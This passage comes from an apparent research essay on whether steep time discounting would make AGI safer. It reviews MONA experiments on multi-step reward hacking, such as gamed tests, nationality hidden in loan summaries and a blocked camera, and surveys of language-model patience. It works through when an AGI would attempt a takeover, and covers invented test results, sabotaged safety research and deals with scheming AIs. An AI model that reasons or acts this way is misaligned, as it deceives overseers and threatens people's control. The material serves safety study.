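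Ordinary safety training also pushes AIs to care about distant consequences. If somebody asks for help building a bomb, developers want the AI to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. People care about consequences at least decades ahead, and will want AIs to avoid poisoning the next century's drinking water.

Barak and Edelman think that short-term AI could still provide most of the benefits. They count designing a bridge or writing software to a specification as short-term goals, because people can evaluate the result on its own merits. They count running a company for a decade as a long-term goal. They expect AI to have a large advantage over people in engineering but a much smaller one as a chief executive, because events further in the future are harder to predict. For example, a sophisticated weather model is far better than a simple rule for the next few days, but hardly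 better for a day next year. They conclude that people with short-term AI assistants could compete successfully with an AI that has long-term plans.

The essay cites as evidence the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. If intelligence were the key to long-term strategy, companies should choose more intelligent leaders. But this comparison covers only the narrow range of human ability, so it is weak evidence about a mind that can do a century of thinking in a year. A commenter on the essay also noted that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match.

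Another part of their case has weakened since 2022. Barak and Edelman could say then that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They expected long tasks to be hard to learn, because the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps at which the agent might fail. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason through difficult problems and work as agents over many steps. Companies now compete to sell agents that can work alone for longer.

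Doing long tasks does not necessarily require patience. Researchers often rate an agent by how long its tasks would take a skilled person, which is different from how far ahead the agent has to care. If a programming job takes a person 100 hours, an agent that works 100 times as fast finishes it in one. If the agent discounts rewards by half for each hour of delay, it would still give the finished job half its full value at the start. A short horizon is a bigger handicap for projects that have to wait for customers, courts or laboratory results.

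For long projects, a company could reward the AGI for each step. Carlsmith imagines somebody who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but has no idea how. Their AI cares only about the reward they give for its next suggestion. If the person can recognize good suggestions, the AI's best strategy is to make suggestions that really do lead to a billion dollars, so it plans for next year even though it doesn't care what happens then.

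This works because it is often easier to check a plan than to invent one. If the person can't tell good plans from bad, Carlsmith expects them to get plans that look good but fail, which is less frightening than getting plans designed for a takeover. He also thinks much of the research needed to make AI safe consists of short tasks that people can check, such as finding bugs or running brief experiments.

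He takes several objections seriously. Some important tasks may be too hard to check, and competitors may do better by training directly for long-term results. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term planner into a dangerous long-term one, for example by connecting it to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards a distant goal and carries out each one. An AGI running at 100 times human speed would also be hard to supervise, because it would produce more than three months of thinking every day and a human would have one working day to check it.

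### MONA: foresight from an overseer

Google DeepMind has tested a version of this arrangement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to consider only the reward for its present action, which is the same as setting γ to zero. An overseer then adds a second reward for how useful the action seems likely to be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

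immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer must judge each step in advance, so its approval can't depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to fool the overseer about the present step.

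They were trying to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up undeserved reward at another. Their experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer rewarded correct tests but didn't check whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured score but wrote better code, according to separate tests that it never saw.
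- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
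- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Under ordinary training, it blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

In the box environment, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent optimized and how accurate the approval was. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, the researchers found a horizon that gave good performance without cheating.

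*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data for a neural network in this environment. Under ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good behaviour from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task well.

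The approval also has to be independent of results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made when given each summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected decisions again. This requirement is awkward for companies, which would want to reward an AI for steps that turned out well.

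MONA prevents the agent from learning excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous AlphaGo move that looked like a mistake to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance. The researchers think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's 2025 account of its safety plans, also warns that a naive form of short-sighted training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many of the uses people want.

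These experiments are the best evidence that a short-sighted agent can do useful work over several steps, but two of the environments had only two steps and the third was a toy environment. In the coding experiment, the researchers even told the model to be a bad programmer at first, so that training had something to improve.

A brain-like AGI would also be harder to keep short-sighted in this way, because concepts that stay active across steps weaken the discount even with γ at zero. If the thought "I'm writing easy tests" is still active one step later, when the AGI passes those tests, the thought gets half the reward's value instead of none. Even a reward 100 steps away would keep about 1% of its value. Designers could prevent this by clearing the AGI's thoughts after every step, but it would then forget what it was doing.

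### How impatient are today's language models?

Language models are the most capable AIs that researchers can question about delayed rewards. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. The choices made by OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve but not an exponential one. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models, though the analysis excluded models that gave no consistent curve.

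If more capable AIs do discount hyperbolically, this kind of impatience gives them a reason to rewrite themselves. The same paper reports that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their values. However, the models were choosing between described outcomes, not resisting actual changes.

Later research suggests that language models are fairly patient and not very consistent. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. They estimated hyperbolic discount rates three to eight times lower than the human rate. A payment lost half its value after about 77 days for people, and after more than 200 days for the models. Reasoning step by step before answering made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

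Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The money was needed within one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. A small Qwen model chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

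*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not respond to delay and extra payment as any normal discounting would predict. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

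Developers may be able to adjust a model's patience directly. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal for long-term thinking to the Qwen model's internal activity, the odds that it preferred a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold. The opposite signal shifted it towards the short term, but stronger signals made its writing worse. The original proposal requires a far larger shift, to the point where the model gives practically zero weight to anything six months away.

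It is also unclear whether these answers predict what a model will do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) predicted seven models' choices between outcomes with 94% accuracy, but reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences from standard economic tests did not consistently predict how models played three cooperation games. Behaviour in one game better predicted behaviour in another.

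The model treats players' discounting and failure to plan as separate causes of short-sighted behaviour. An agent that ignores next year because it can't plan that far ahead is safe only until somebody improves its planning, whereas an agent that is actually impatient should remain so after the improvement. Anyone testing an AGI's impatience would need to distinguish the two.

Very little of this evidence carries over to a brain-like AGI. Language models learned about money and waiting from human writing, so their hyperbolic answers may only reflect how people talk about delayed payments. The models also never receive the $1,000. A brain-like AGI's time preferences would depend on its reward function, its value function and any discounting code its designers added. The evidence does suggest that designers should measure which rewards the AGI actually gives up to get others later, and repeat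 the measurement as it becomes more capable, because consistent answers to a questionnaire could still fail to predict its behaviour.

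## Does impatience create dangers of its own?

If designers manage to build an AGI that stays impatient and still does useful work, it would have little reason to scheme for power next year, but the same impatience would make it largely indifferent to what happened to anyone by then.

A brain-like AGI that runs a factory, discounts the future with a half-life of one month and sincerely dislikes hurting people would stop a machine immediately to save a worker's finger. But if a cheap solvent gives the workers cancer in 20 years, each of those deaths counts only about 10⁻⁷² as much as a death today. The AGI would use the solvent even if the fumes would eventually kill everyone on Earth and the only benefit was finishing the shift a second earlier.

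Designers could try using two discount rates, a steep one for the AGI's own rewards and a gentle one for human welfare. One commenter in an online debate about discounting recommended roughly this. The commenter wanted machines to discount rewards such as praise steeply, so that they wouldn't make long-term plans to get more, but to discount human welfare at the same rate people do. Otherwise, a machine that cared only about people's present welfare could credibly threaten them with a horrible future.

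But an AGI that cares about people's health in 20 years has a long-term goal again, and power might help it achieve that goal. A rule against exposing people to known carcinogens would be safer, because the AGI would break the rule as soon as it exposed someone, however late the harm came. Such rules cover only harms that somebody thought of in advance, though.

### Punishment that comes too late

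People who don't mind harming others may still behave well because they expect punishment. Suppose an AGI discounts future rewards with a half-life of one day and has a 50% chance of getting caught. If the punishment comes within the hour, a penalty slightly more than twice the gain will deter it. If the punishment comes a week later, the penalty has to be 256 times the gain, and after 30 days, more than two billion times. Humans may have no penalty that large, since the worst they can do to an AGI is probably to take away its future rewards, which it barely values.

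The human evidence fits this picture only loosely. *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) used a 1966 school survey that asked 13,606 thirteen-year-olds in the Stockholm area whether they would choose 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years (in 2013 prices), and how certain they were. The researchers then looked up the criminal records of 6,749 of the boys from age 15 to 31.

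About 29% of the boys had a conviction. Those who had certainly preferred to wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have one than those who had certainly wanted the money now, after controlling for their parents' education and income and their own intelligence test scores. The published version, *Time Discounting and Criminal Behavior* (2016), reports that the association between discounting and crime is about a third as large as the one between intelligence and crime.

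Only the most impatient boys had more convictions than those who would have waited. Boys who would "probably" have taken the 900 kronor did not. Anyone who prefers the 900 kronor discounts the future by at least 58% a year. At that rate, years 11 to 20 of a prison sentence have a hundredth of the weight of the first ten, so doubling a ten-year sentence would add very little deterrence.

The survey question was hypothetical, and the association may not be causal. Stated impatience was a better predictor of whether a boy would offend than of how often. Controlling for years of schooling reduced most of the estimates by about 40%, so impatience may lead to crime partly by making people leave school early, which is hardly relevant to an AGI. The study also doesn't test whether punishment deters impatient people less. Åkerlund and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Florida, where Lee and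 McCrary found that the much harsher penalties that apply from age 18 reduced offending only slightly.

Later research links impatience more to theft than to violence. The University of Zurich's *Understanding Who Commits Which Crimes* describes an experiment in which 5,400 Danish men aged 15 to 20 made choices for real money. Impatience and a taste for risk predicted property crime, while poor self-control predicted violent, drug and sexual offences. Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, concluded that the people most prone to crime are also the least responsive to stricter sanctions.

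Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Value preference in forensic population*, reviewed 25 studies of offenders and found that impatience was associated with crime in general but only tenuously with violence. Of the two studies that followed people over time, one found that impatience predicted the number of convictions among 411 British men, but the other found that it did not predict violent or property crime among 215 Dutch parolees with substance use disorders.

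One experiment in the review is especially relevant to plans for closely supervising an impatient AGI. It studied 204 people attending an Australian drug court, some of whom received more intensive supervision than usual. The extra supervision was associated with less drug use among participants who were patient, but not among those who were impatient. This result may not apply to an AGI, because addiction may be a special case and software, unlike a court, can punish an AGI within seconds. However, fast punishment deters only misbehaviour that a monitor can recognize immediately.

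### Lies that only have to work today

An impatient AGI has little reason to behave well for months so that it can betray people later, but many lies benefit the liar immediately. Suppose an AGI whose discounting has a half-life of one hour can win approval now by inventing a test result. It would lie even if people were certain to find out tomorrow and the penalty were a thousand times as large as the gain, because the delay would reduce the penalty's weight to less than a ten-thousandth of the gain's.

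Carlsmith's warning about plans that look good but fail also applies to an impatient AGI. In an example from Byrnes, people ask an AGI for a plan to make superintelligence safe, and it only wants them to be pleased with its answer in the short term. People do believe in wrong plans, since experts disagree and can't all be right. The harm could therefore be enormous even if the AGI didn't intend to harm anyone.

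A milder version of the problem may already exist. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* focuses mainly on an AI that largely wants to help but is so keen to score well that its safety research is too sloppy to be useful. The paper describes this as somewhat similar to the current situation.

If people needed a week to check the AGI's work, withholding its reward until they had finished would not help, because an AGI that discounts rewards with a half-life of one hour won't work for a reward that late. Designers would have to reward it before they knew whether its work was good, or make it more patient.

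### Strike now or wait?

Impatience also makes a quick, risky theft more attractive than slow, lawful earning. If a reward loses half its value to an AGI with each month of delay, servers it could buy after a year of earning are worth only 1/4,096 as much to it as servers today. It would rather try to steal them now with a 1% chance of success, unless getting caught brought an immediate penalty.

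The same is true of an attempt to take over. Suppose an AGI has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in two years. With a half-life of one month, the later attempt is 24 half-lives away, so it is worth 0.6 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000004 of a certain success today. The immediate attempt is worth 0.1, so the AGI acts now. With a half-life of five years, the later attempt is worth 0.6 × 2⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.45, so the AGI waits. It prefers to wait whenever its half-life is longer than about nine months.

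Whether the impatient AGI strikes depends on what it would lose. The table assumes that failure means permanent shutdown, that carrying on with its ordinary work forever has a value of 1, and that success has a value of 20.

| Option | Half-life of one month | Half-life of five years |
|---|---|---|
| Never try | 1 | 1 |
| Try now, with a 10% chance | 2 | 2 |
| Work for two years, then try with a 60% chance | just over 1 | 9.3 |

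If success were only five times as good as carrying on, an immediate attempt would be worth half as much as carrying on, so the impatient AGI would keep working. It would also make no effort to improve its chances. But if its chances rose to 60% for some other reason, perhaps because people gave it more access, an attempt would be worth three times as much as carrying on, and it would try.

An AGI with human-like hyperbolic discounting would be harder to predict, because its preference could reverse as the options got closer. If it gave half weight to a benefit one month away, it would choose a 10% chance of seizing power now over a 60% chance in two years. But if testers asked it to choose between a 10% chance in ten years and a 60% chance in twelve, it would prefer to wait.

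Forethought's proposal to make AIs risk-averse addresses this danger more directly, because a risk-averse AI would be reluctant to attempt any rebellion with a significant chance of failure. If the AGI valued success at only 1.5 times its ordinary work, even an immediate attempt with a 60% chance of success would be worth 0.9 times that work, so neither the patient nor the impatient version would try.

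### Failed attempts as warnings

For people watching the AGI, a takeover attempt now that has a 90% chance of failing may be better than one that comes after two quiet years and will probably succeed. *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates the second case with a story set in 2028. An AI called CoCo-Q wants power but knows it has little chance of getting it. It does most of its work normally, subtly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. Because there has been no major incident, company leaders and governments reject calls for a slowdown, and CoCo-Q's successor takes over.

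An impatient CoCo-Q might have tried something hopeless and been caught. One reader of the post thought that catching an AI in the act would lead people to put much more effort into preventing a catastrophe, even if competition made a long pause difficult.

People can also learn more from an AGI's good behaviour if they know it is impatient. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that the AGI wants power. If an impatient AGI wanted power, there would be a 90% chance that it would have made a detectable attempt by now, compared with only 10% for a patient one. After seeing no attempt, people should lower their estimate to 9% if the AGI is impatient, but only to 47% if it is patient.

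How much a warning helps depends on how people respond. If they restarted the AGI unchanged after every failure, and each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 61% by the ninth attempt, slightly above the patient AGI's 60% chance in a single attempt. A failed attempt could also do serious damage, because an AGI that doesn't care about next week has no reason to avoid wrecking a hospital's computers.

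Training the AGI not to try again might be worse still. Redwood Research describes a process in which developers punish the misbehaviour they catch and, with each round, produce an AI that is harder to detect or more patient. Punishing the AGI's early attempts could therefore remove the impatience that made them early, unless separate code fixed its discount rate.

### Bargaining with an impatient AI

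An AGI that wants its rewards soon may be easier to trade with. The commenter who suggested two discount rates had first recommended steep discounting because very patient AIs would be hard to control through market incentives. Another commenter replied that the machine would soon have "all the chips", leaving people with nothing to bargain with. In that commenter's view, people would do better to program its goals. The first commenter expected an impatient machine to spend its chips instead of investing them. The second thought this hardly mattered, because a machine more powerful than people would probably get its way whatever its discount rate.

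If the machine respects property, Becker's result about impatient households supports the first commenter, because an impatient machine would sell its capital to more patient owners. But a machine that can take what it wants within minutes has no need to trade. Bargaining is therefore most promising with AIs that are still too weak to take what they want that quickly.

*Making deals with early schemers* suggests one such bargain, in which people would donate money to a foundation that would spend it on the AI's behalf. In return, the AI would provide evidence that it is misaligned, or help honestly with safety research. People would keep most of the money in escrow until they could verify that the AI had kept its side. The post acknowledges that this arrangement fails if the AI has a high discount rate.

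Compensating the AI immediately would solve this problem and make the offer more credible, since an AI may reasonably doubt that people will honour a long-term promise or let it keep its money. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours quick compensation that people can't reverse. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* lists options including reward, computing time and an agreement not to run copies of the AI on certain inputs. These require few resources, and the AI can verify them more easily than a promise about the distant future.

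The same notes point out that AIs with mainly short-term concerns pose less risk of takeover, so people have less to gain from making deals with them. People would gain more from a deal with an AI that had a human-like mixture of short- and long-term concerns, because it might want power but accept immediate concessions instead. A brain-like AGI that discounted hyperbolically could easily have this mixture.

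Impatience would make the AGI's promises less reliable. Suppose it values a payment half as much for each hour the payment is delayed, and it receives a steady stream of payments for as long as it behaves. The whole future stream is worth only as much to it as about 87 minutes of payments received immediately, so it would cheat for any immediate gain larger than that. People should therefore buy things the AGI can hand over on the spot, such as proof that it has been hiding its abilities, rather than a promise to behave next month.

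Redwood Research proposes keeping the AI satisfied by giving it nearly everything it wants after each task, provided that this takes few resources and nobody catches it behaving dangerously. If the AI values this guaranteed outcome 99% as much as the best outcome it could get by subversion, subversion makes sense only when it is more than 99% sure of success. It would not make an attempt with a 10% chance of success. People would then lose the warning a failed attempt might have given them, but Redwood Research thinks the trade is worthwhile and does not want anyone to increase the near-term risk on purpose.

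An impatient AGI would help anyone who rewarded it immediately, not just its developers. According to the taxonomy, developers may be unable to outbid others who can offer an AI what it wants. If a spy offered the AGI a reward today, developers couldn't compete by promising it rewards next year.
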